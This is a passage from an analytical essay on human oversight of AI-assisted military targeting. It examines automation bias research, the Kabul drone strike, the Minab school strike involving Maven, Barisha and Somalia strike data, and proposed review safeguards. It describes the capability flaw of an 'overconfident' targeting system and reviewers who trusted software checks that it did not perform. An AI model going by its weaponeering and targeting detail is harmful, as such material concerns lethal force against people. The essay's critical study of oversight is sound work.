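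The study also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These rates may not mean that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, because the cadet figure appears to include rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four-ninths of these should have included AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds, close to the study's total of 516. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the 516, and the researchers counted 229 as aversion. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right without help, so in many of those 229 they had probably just kept a correct answer.

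The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it may not come from military training. Members of the public took the survey three years earlier, before AI chatbots became common. They also got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, close to chance, so the two groups started with very different levels of skill. Adjusting for practice scores helps but can't remove every such difference. The cadets were also students identifying pictures in a survey, without the pressure of a pending strike or a senior officer asking for more targets.

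For targeting, the study's most important limit is that it tested only whether people follow wrong advice, not whether they notice something the AI has left out. The researchers also excluded the harder rounds from their measure of automation bias, because one feature of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could check the advice by eye. A commander reviewing a recommended bomb is often similarly unable to check the advice.

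Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested, but whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is sensible if the testing was relevant. But Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Staff who hear only that the model passed its tests may trust it more than they should. The paper argues for regulation and reports no experiment of its own.

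A tool's good performance can make reviewers less careful. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of earlier experiments found more automation bias when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose 200 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are flawed, and wary reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so they approve 40. If a better tool has only 50 flawed recommendations in 1,000, but reviewers have come to trust it and catch just 20 percent of them, they also approve 40.

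Officers may also approve recommendations uncritically because of their orders rather than bias, a distinction the West Point study also makes. If a headquarters tells its staff to rely on the software, or gives an officer 20 seconds per name, as one officer in Gaza described, the fault lies mainly with the order, and training the officer to be more sceptical would do little to fix it.

Rejecting a software recommendation can also kill civilians. In 1988, according to the study, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Reviewers therefore can't aim only to reject more recommendations.

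It is tempting to think that a person and an AI will correct each other's mistakes if they assess a strike together. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* simulates this for a cyber attack on an air-defence network in a coastal city, where the disruption could also cut hospital data links. The modellers gave the human an expertise of 0.50 and the AI a competence of 0.40, and set equations for how these and other quantities change over an hour of planning. For example, the AI's authority changes at the rate

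$$0.45 \times \text{trust} + 0.35 \times \text{shared awareness} - 0.25 \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The simulation's proportionality score was positive for only 44 percent of the hour, so the simulated team would have had to delay, abandon or replan the attack. This is weak evidence against joint human-AI decisions because the model makes the attack's military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so the score falls when trust in the AI collapses. In reality, disabling an air-defence network is worth about the same whoever decided to do it. The simulation also had no human participants, so its result can only suggest questions for an experiment.

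### Eight hours of watching a car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed three men and seven children. No AI recommendation appears in the published findings, so the case shows how human review can fail without one.

Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and intelligence indicated more attacks were imminent. CBS News reports that officials were acting on information that a Toyota Corolla would be used in one of them. According to Roque in *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike cell in Qatar followed Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker, and wrongly identified him as a threat.

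Before the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021, staff watched the target car for eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said found in the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) that they genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. He attributed the deaths to execution errors, along with confirmation bias (reading new information as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. He found no violation of the law of war. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown".

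Longer observation can make analysts more confident without giving them better evidence, which may be why eight hours of it didn't expose the mistake. Suppose only one in 100 cars that match a tip carries a bomb, and analysts watch one driver do ten ordinary things, such as stopping at an office or loading a container. If an aid worker is just as likely as a bomber to do each of them, the chance that the driver is a bomber is still 1 percent at the end. If the analysts wrongly treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber, their estimate rises to 39 percent after six acts and 91 percent after ten.

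They also missed the children, although Said told reporters that video showed a child near the car two minutes before launch. He said this was "100 percent not obvious" even to an image analyst, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. Two minutes may have been enough time to stop the attack, but only if someone was looking for a reason to do so.

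Said recommended better checks for civilians and a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to challenge the others' conclusions. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he describes this person pointing out that the same activity could be nefarious or very benign. In the calculation above, that challenge would bring the analysts back towards 1 percent. The idea is good, but it rests on an investigator's judgment about one case, and nobody seems to have published a test of whether a red team changes decisions when a crew is in a hurry.

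Said warned against drawing conclusions about the whole drone programme from a strike he called "very unique", but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises profound questions about the programme's methods. It seems safe to draw a narrower lesson, that several people looking at the same information with the same initial belief provide much weaker protection than you would expect from their number.

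### Why a wrong bomb or hour is hard to see

A bad choice of weapon or strike time usually has no visible sign like those that can reveal a wrong target. Somebody could have found the error in the Kabul strike by learning more about the driver, and a reviewer can catch a wrong building by getting a recent image or asking someone who knows the street.

| Error | What the file shows | What would reveal the error |
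|---|---|---|
| Wrong building | A headquarters at these coordinates | A recent image or a local source |
| Warhead too large | A bomb that will destroy the target | The estimate for a smaller bomb |
| Wrong fuze | A correct estimate for the fuze listed | The estimate with a delay fuze |
| Wrong hour | A target that is present and an aircraft that is free | The estimates for other hours |

To find any of the last three errors, the reviewer has to compare the plan with another one. If the software shows only its top choice, the reviewer has to think of an alternative and get somebody to calculate it, which is a lot to do in 29 minutes.

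The plan also looks complete, because the file has no blank field for a factor that the program ignores. Unlike the subtle errors in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, an unnecessarily large bomb doesn't make the strike less likely to work.

Reviewers may never learn that they approved a bad plan. If the aircraft returns and the target is destroyed, the strike goes into the record as a success. Unless somebody counts the dead and calculates what a smaller bomb would have done, the reviewer has no reason to be more suspicious next time.

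Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 percent of them have a harmful choice of weapon or strike time. If reviewers catch half of those 50 and wrongly reject none of the others, they approve 975 strikes, of which 25 are flawed. In the earlier example, the worse way to attack the target had an expected civilian harm of 4 and the better one 1. If each flawed strike adds the same 3 units, the 25 together add 75 units of expected harm. A commander who picks 20 approved strikes at random and reviews them without error still has about a 60 percent chance of finding no flawed ones.

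Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations are flawed and a reviewer catches half of the flawed ones, leaving 25 bad approvals. A second reviewer who independently catches half of what the first one missed would reduce that number to about 12. But if the first reviewer missed those 25 because the files left out details such as a nearby clinic, a second reviewer with the same files will miss them too. Improving the software can help as much as improving the review. With one reviewer, cutting the share of flawed recommendations from 5 to 2 percent leaves 10 bad approvals, the same as raising the catch rate from 50 to 80 percent.

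### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to make reviewers give a reason for accepting the weapon and the hour. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in the West Point study, found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. This suggests that reviewers should write the reason themselves, since it is easy to sign one drafted by software without thinking. Better still, they could note the weapon and hour they expect before seeing the recommendation. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much this helped. At three minutes each, written reasons for 1,000 strikes would take 50 hours, about a tenth of the time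 twenty reviewers have in a day.

Displaying alternatives deals more directly with errors in weapon and timing. The screen could show the least harmful alternative from the approval file next to the recommended option. Showing hundreds of options, as some of the DASH-2 tools could have done, would make the useful ones hard to find. The argument for this remedy is logically strong, but neither the West Point study nor the Kabul investigation tested it. It also fails if the software calculates harm from the same incomplete data for every option, because a clinic missing from the database may appear safe from both the large bomb and the small one.

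A headquarters could also plant test cases, slipping recommendations with a known fault into the normal flow to see whether reviewers catch them. The attraction is that this measures the catch rate, which nobody can learn from real cases alone. If reviewers catch a share $c$ of flawed recommendations, then

$$\text{flawed recommendations missed} = \text{flawed recommendations caught} \times \frac{1-c}{c}$$

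If reviewers caught 25 real faults and the share they catch, $c$, is 0.5, they probably missed another 25. If $c$ is only 0.2, they missed about 100. Estimating $c$ takes a fair number of tests, because catching 10 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 27 to 73 percent. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. Planted cases can measure targeting decisions, but evidence that they improve them appears to be lacking. The system must also make it impossible for a test case to reach an aircraft, which is a serious objection to running tests during a war. Exercises are safer, although people who know they are in an exercise may be more alert.

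Audits of rejection rates are easier because they use records that a headquarters should already have, but the rate alone is ambiguous. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are bad, reviewers who reject 25 might have caught half of the bad ones. Had they rejected 25 at random, they would have caught only one or two, and the rejection rate would be the same. A rate near zero could mean that the software rarely makes bad recommendations or that reviewers aren't really checking them.

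Changes in the rejection rate are more informative than the rate itself. If it falls whenever the daily number of strikes rises, reviewers are probably checking less. Auditors should also re-examine a random sample of approvals. They should count plans that staff changed or delayed, because objections don't always end in a formal rejection.

A limit on pace would give every strike a minimum amount of review. If twenty reviewers were on duty at all times and each strike took one of them 45 minutes, the limit would be 640 strikes a day. The rule would need an exemption for urgent targets, such as a missile launcher about to fire. The evidence is indirect. Participants in the West Point study had 7 or 10 seconds, so it can't show what more time would have done, and in Kabul eight hours of watching weren't enough. A limit on pace is probably necessary for careful review in a large campaign, but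 reviewers also need something to compare the plan with.

All five remedies need staff, but The Economist reports that the civilian-harm team inside Central Command had shrunk to a third of its earlier size, with the largest losses among people who worked on planning and in strike cells. They are the staff best placed to ask whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

### Whether faster tools leave more time to check

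Supporters of targeting software can argue that it gives reviewers more time for judgment by doing the searching and copying for them. According to The Economist, Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led the Army's development of Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps, cited a classified study in which the system let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. Outsiders can't examine that study, but if the saving is real, a force could keep the other nine-tenths of its staff to check the plans.

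Suppose staff have 30 minutes for each strike and spend 25 gathering information and 5 checking the plan. If software cuts the gathering to one minute, the time left for checking depends on how many more strikes the force decides to plan with the same staff.

| Number of strikes | Minutes per strike | Minutes left for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 30 | 29 |
| Three times as many | 10 | 9 |
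| Five times as many | 6 | 5 |
| Ten times as many | 3 | 2 |
| Thirty times as many | 1 | 0 |

Even with three times as many strikes, reviewers have nearly twice as long for each check as they did before, but once strikes increase more than fivefold, they have less time than before. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300, a thirtyfold increase, and hoped to reach 3,000.

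The software may also make each check more effective. An officer told The Economist that these tools tend to be better than a harried analyst at identifying civilian objects. The magazine says the modernised systems are far better at minimising civilian casualties per strike, but cites no figures. An Israeli source told it that AI helps a careful intelligence officer reduce collateral damage but will also help a careless one produce more targets.

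A force that claims its software has freed time for review could support the claim with its own records. It could calculate how long each file was available for review, from its arrival to the commander's signature, and compare those times with the ones from before the software came into use.

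## Finding out which step failed after civilians are killed

When a strike kills civilians, investigators have to work out whether the fault lay in the target data, the choice of weapon, the timing, the approval or the weapon itself, because the remedy depends on the answer. For example, a smaller bomb does little to protect people in a building that should never have been on the target list.

### Three assessments after a strike

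US doctrine requires three assessments after an attack, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019). One of these, battle damage assessment, covers the effect on the target in three phases. Analysts first estimate the physical damage, then judge whether the target still functions and how long repairs would take. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually handles the third phase, assessing how the damage affected the enemy's wider system, such as a whole naval command.

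A wrong target is more likely to show up in the second phase than in the first. If a bomb levelled the post office but the brigade's radio traffic continued as before, the first phase would record a destroyed building, which looks like a success. In the second phase, the continued traffic should prompt somebody to ask whether the brigade was there at all.

Collateral damage assessment compares the forecast made before the strike with the damage that analysts observed, inferred or heard about afterwards. The Joint Chiefs list four possible causes of such damage: lack of positive identification, munition malfunction, secondary explosions and human error. They say there may be others, but of the four listed, only "human error" could cover an unnecessarily large bomb or a badly timed strike. The database entry contains only a yes or no, a free-text comment and the level at which the estimate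 came out low. It is also unclear who is responsible for the assessment, since one passage gives the main responsibility to intelligence staff and a table calls it an operations function.

The bigger weakness is that analysts mostly look for collateral damage outside the target boundary. They're supposed to look inside as well if a civilian object there has been damaged, but that only works if somebody knows the object is civilian. If the database lists the whole building as a military facility, deaths inside will look like the intended effect until someone reports otherwise.

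The third assessment, munitions effectiveness, evaluates whether the weapon performed as expected. The best evidence is that somebody saw it hit, followed by smoke or secondary explosions, and then the crew's report that they released it correctly. For weapons that steer to coordinates, staff often have only the crew's report and need satellite images as well. They can also enter the actual impact points into the weaponeering software to see what damage should have followed, for example when a pilot dropped only three of four planned bombs.

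This process is the best of the three for separating a malfunction from a bad plan. If the bomb hit its aimpoint and detonated as set, the fault lies in an earlier step. But the stated purpose of the process is to make the force more effective, so a bomb that was too weak leads to a recommendation, while one twice as powerful as necessary is treated as having performed as expected.

Finding out which step failed depends on records, and the Joint Chiefs warn that some of the data can be lost if it isn't collected quickly. Their list of records to collect after a campaign includes orders, mission reports, cockpit video and the messages that some weapons transmit just before impact. It doesn't specifically mention the rankings produced by planning software, although a general instruction to document the first five phases of targeting arguably covers them.

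### The trace each failure leaves

The table lists what an investigator might look for. It is unofficial and combines the Joint Chiefs' assessments with the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

| Failed step | Sign it leaves | Records to ask for | Software records to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target data | The weapon hit its aimpoint, but the place was not what the target folder described | The target record with every change, the dates of its images, analysts' notes in other databases | The data the program used, their age, any warning it gave and who dismissed it |
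| Munition | Right target, but damage well beyond what the task needed | The weaponeering solutions, the damage estimate, the weapon and fuze actually loaded, the stock that day | The full ranked list with rejected options, their scores and the weight on civilian harm |
| Time | Right target and weapon, but more people present than estimated, or the target gone | The times of the last sighting, estimate, approval and impact; estimates for other hours | Every change to the schedule, with the rejected slots |
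| Approval | The folder contained a warning, and somebody approved the strike anyway | The approval file with arrival and signing times, legal advice and objections | What the approver's screen displayed, and for how long |
| Weapon malfunction | An impact away from the aimpoint, a dud, or a burst at the wrong moment | Strike video, the mission report, craters and fragments, any message sent before impact | The coordinates and fuze setting the program sent, compared with those loaded |

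It makes sense to start with the last row. Physical evidence disappears first, and ruling out a malfunction directs attention to the plan.

The rejected options are especially important because investigators can use them to tell whether a less harmful bomb was ranked too low or never made the list, two failures that look identical from outside. Without the log, an investigator who finds an oversized crater can tell that the bomb was too large but not why anyone used it.

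More than one step can fail. Investigators can test each step by asking whether correcting it alone would have prevented the deaths. The answer may be yes for several steps, so the shares of blame need not add up to 100 percent. Arguments about whether "humans" or "AI" caused a disaster often wrongly assume that they must.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Reports agree that more than 100 children died but differ on the exact toll. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't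 conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died. Since 168 is the total toll in one account and the number of children in another, someone may have confused the two.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Military Times cites, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school had its own entrances, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, but the US target database still listed it as a military facility.

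In 2019, one analyst logged the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the database staff use to develop targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

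The rules on who may edit an entry could have made this worse. Under the 2019 instruction, only a designated "responsible producer" may create or change a target record. A force in combat can ask to share that authority, but the original producer keeps final authority. This protects the database from careless edits, but an analyst who spots a playground may have to message another organisation. In 2019 the message went to a place that organisation apparently didn't check.

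The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared, so its age may not fully explain why the school was missed. A reviewer who checks only that a building is still standing will miss a school even in a new image. Under the 2015 rules on damage estimates, any image older than 90 days should still have led to a warning to the commander.

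The opening US attack came in daylight on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and was timed to the Israeli "trigger event" described in the previous section. The number of dead children indicates that the school was in use. The exact time of impact is less well documented, at least in the officials' accounts of the investigation. An attack on the same building at three in the morning would probably have killed few pupils or none. But staff who thought they were attacking a naval facility had no reason to check how many people would be in a school during the day, let alone to time the attack accordingly.

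### Why guidance made no difference

The Tomahawks' guidance seems to have worked. The naval installation was less than 100 yards (about 90 m) from the school. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that guidance fails on 2 percent of shots and that a missile with working guidance almost never lands 90 m off. If both missiles had been aimed at the base, both would have had to fail, a 1 in 2,500 chance if the failures were independent, and then stray in the same direction. A shared cause, such as jammed satellite signals, would make this more likely, but wrong coordinates still explain two hits on the school much better. According to Military Times, sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence.

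The staff presumably had accurate coordinates for a building they had misidentified. Cutting the total error from 15 m to 1 m would therefore have made a direct hit on the school more certain.

The damage estimate would not have helped either, because the pupils were inside the target, and the method's first four levels largely don't cover civilians there. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker with no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the main problem was how close the military object was to the school, which would point to using a smaller warhead. But if the school itself was the aimpoint, distance was not the problem, and a smaller warhead might have killed fewer children but would still have been aimed at a school.

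### Were humans to blame?

In March 2026 former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, had caused the error (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). They reasoned that the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades and that military lawyers had examined. In their account, analysts failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, or failed to add what they knew to the database. Reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing new images with old ones they had little reason to doubt it.

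Later disclosures by officials support this in that people made the faulty entry before the war. But officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation described a larger role for software when they spoke to the Los Angeles Times in September. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it appeared among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, but much of that work now took several minutes. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials said this was relying too much on AI, and they didn't know where the expectation had come from.

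Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the officials' account, because software can contribute to an error without malfunctioning if people stop doing a check because they believe the program does it. It is then true that "humans are to blame", but the same could be said of almost any failure in which people misused a tool.

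CNN's reporting points to a third step, the commanders' approval of the strikes. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* summarises CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two sources put this down to "expediency". This fits with the account that staff were waiting for a warning from Maven only if the database warnings never reached the screen that most people used. Developers need to display hidden warnings, but when commanders override a warning, somebody needs the power to stop the strike, or at least the duty to write down why it went ahead.

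The table applies the one-correction test to what is publicly known.

| Step | What is known about Minab | Would correcting it alone have saved the pupils? |
|---|---|---|
| Target data | A school still in the database as a military facility | Yes, because it would have come off the target list |
| Munition | Two Tomahawk missiles | Probably not |
| Time | Daylight on a school day | Probably, if the attack had come at night |
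| Approval | Warnings about old data reportedly bypassed | Probably, if someone had then looked at the site again |
| Weapon malfunction | None reported | No |

The target record still deserves most of the emphasis. A night attack would have spared the pupils by luck, and might have killed more people in homes elsewhere.

Much about AI's role remains unknown. Nobody has published what Maven displayed about the age of the record, how it ranked the site, or how long anyone looked at the result. Military Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranks targets inside Maven, but that doesn't show what Claude did with this one. It is also unclear whether commanders asked for the optional vetting by intelligence agencies, or whether reviewers asked for the computer comparison of images available for doubtful cases. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip the agencies' vetting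 on the first day of a campaign. Most of this information should be in the system's logs, if the Pentagon kept them.

### The official findings so far

The first two phases of the battle damage assessment were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen, the third phase had not begun by early July, although analysts almost always start it right after a noteworthy strike. One source said the third phase wouldn't have determined who was at fault but could have served as evidence. A US official said a separate investigation was meant to replace it, and that the two could not run at the same time. The source disputed this.

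The investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed more examination. That may be true, but the command that carried out the strike also controls the findings, and Cohen's sources say only a handful of its officers may see them. So commanders who were still bombing Iran could not learn from interviews about how the mistake had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. As of December 2026, the Pentagon appears not to have released the report.

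The most detailed official finding comes from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which concluded in September that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this was worse than negligence, the Los Angeles Times reports. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and one in Lamerd the same day, which killed 22 people, were war crimes, specifically indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the 18-page report isn't binding. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at one point suggested Iran was at fault, according to the Los Angeles Times, and in July he told Fox News he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had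 happened. Other officials say the United States does not target civilians and the matter is under investigation.

### Barisha, 2019

Investigators can request software records only if they know that software was used. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven's image recognition detected their vehicle, which US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

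The software apparently worked as its designers intended, because the vehicle it detected was really there. But it couldn't positively identify the people inside as a threat. During a raid, a detection may look like a warning, even though it establishes only that something is there. To find the failed step, investigators would need to know what the commander saw and heard between the detection and the order to fire.

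The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the project, so for seven years neither Barakat nor the journalists who took up his case could have known to ask for the detection log.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached Somalia in December 2017, at an air base used by US special forces. Shabibi used Airwars' records of strikes and civilian deaths to compare the two years on either side of that date.

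| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (at least) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths rose by 54. At the earlier rate of 0.39 per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the additional deaths and the higher rate for only 19. The rise in the rate could also easily be due to chance. Even if every death were an independent event, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five. Because deaths come in clusters, such a gap is even more likely to arise by chance, and two unusually deadly strikes could account for all 19.

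In 2017, before Maven arrived, the Trump administration also changed the rules for strikes, replacing a policy that had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. We can't separate the effect of that change from Maven's with these totals. Suppose strikes killed an average of 0.3 civilians each under the old rules and 0.6 under the new ones, and that 19 of the 64 earlier strikes took place under the new rules. The earlier average would be 0.39, as observed. The later average without Maven would be 0.6, or about 92 deaths. On those invented figures, the actual 79 deaths would mean that Maven had saved 13 people. If the rules had a small enough effect, the same totals would mean that Maven had added deaths.

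A study backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism gives some independent reason to take the rules seriously. It examined 884 US and coalition air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the study linked the civilian toll to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much civilian harm commanders may accept. It also found especially high losses at night and in the early morning. This is also a correlation, and because the study relies on Airwars' data, it isn't an independent check on the Somali counts.

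We also don't know how many of the 153 strikes used Maven, because that is classified. The official who led its introduction told Manson that Somalia was more of a "free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the result elsewhere. The Intercept published the analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, which is accurate about the sequence of events. The figures do support the more careful claim in both versions that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm.

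The number of civilian deaths in Somalia is disputed. US Africa Command has confirmed only six over its years of operations there, while Airwars has recorded 103 suspected incidents with up to 170 deaths, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing the Guardian. Six deaths would be too few for a before-and-after comparison.

A case from November 2025 shows how such a gap can arise. The Guardian reported that a US attack on the town of Jamaame had killed 12 civilians, eight of them children. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that Africa Command confirmed strikes in the area on 14 and 15 November but did not accept responsibility for the deaths. The command requires a preponderance of evidence, meaning that US responsibility must be more likely than not. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency counted 12 civilian deaths between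 16 and 18 November, but there was ground fighting as well as air strikes in that period, so its figures don't show who caused them. The command did not say whether it had interviewed relatives or hospital staff. A command that applies a demanding standard without seeking witnesses who could provide the evidence would count few civilian deaths, however many it had caused. When it concludes that it harmed nobody, it has no reason to look for a failed step.

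### The case for software that catches errors

Minab is a good example for those who think AI can reduce civilian harm. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make the same error. An internet search would have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Targeting specialists told reporters they hope target lists will be checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining whatever looks odd. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

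This seems plausible, but the evidence is weak. One unnamed person reports the anomalies and gives no count or false-alarm rate. The example also relies on hindsight, because anyone who already knows there is a school at an address will find it. A tool has to do the same for thousands of buildings without that knowledge, in places where many schools have no website. By Albergotti's own account, military AI at the time of the strike was mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, so it wasn't checking for this kind of error.

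Older tests also suggest caution about trusting software as a checker. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but rated its own confidence at 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, according to Military Times. Current systems are surely better, but a checker this overconfident would pass a mistaken record without flagging it.

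Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains five mistaken ones, and a program flags 90 percent of the mistaken targets and 10 percent of the sound ones. It would raise about 104 flags, of which four or five would mark mistaken targets. If a person needs 45 minutes to examine each flag, reviewing them all would take 78 hours, or about four hours for twenty reviewers. The force would probably avoid four strikes on places like the Minab school, which seems well worth the time. But more than 95 percent of the flags would be false alarms, and a commander in a hurry could easily start to bypass them, as commanders reportedly did with the database warnings.

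Albergotti compares the debate with the one over self-driving cars, where a single accident can obscure a better average record. He partly concedes that the analogy is weak because faster targeting lets a force make many more strikes, whereas a safer car doesn't usually cause people to drive ten times as far. In Somalia the number of strikes mattered more than the rate.

An ordinary link between two databases, with no AI, is the correction that would most directly have helped in Minab. Somebody had already noted the changes in 2019, and the link could have passed that note to the people who needed it.

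### The 2022 action plan and its staff

People have to examine the flags that software raises, and the United States had begun to build a staff that could do this. After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. Under the plan, the Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and placed specialists in its commands. Before a strike, these specialists could map the civilian surroundings, assess whether civilians were present and develop lower-risk options. Developing those options is close to comparing weapons and strike times, which approval files tend to omit.

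Most of those specialists are gone. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The earlier figures from the department's report and The Economist show somewhat smaller cuts, perhaps because they cover different dates or posts, but by any of these counts, the staff is too small to review a large campaign.

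No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning. Because of that decision, restoring the posts alone would not have changed the outcome. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so skipping them broke no rule.

The officials themselves say it is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school. The team might have worked from the same database, but mapping the civilian surroundings of a target includes looking for schools, and this one had a website and a painted playground. If each review took two hours, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which is about a year for one person or five working weeks for ten. Having ten people do the reviews was feasible because the targets had been in preparation for months.
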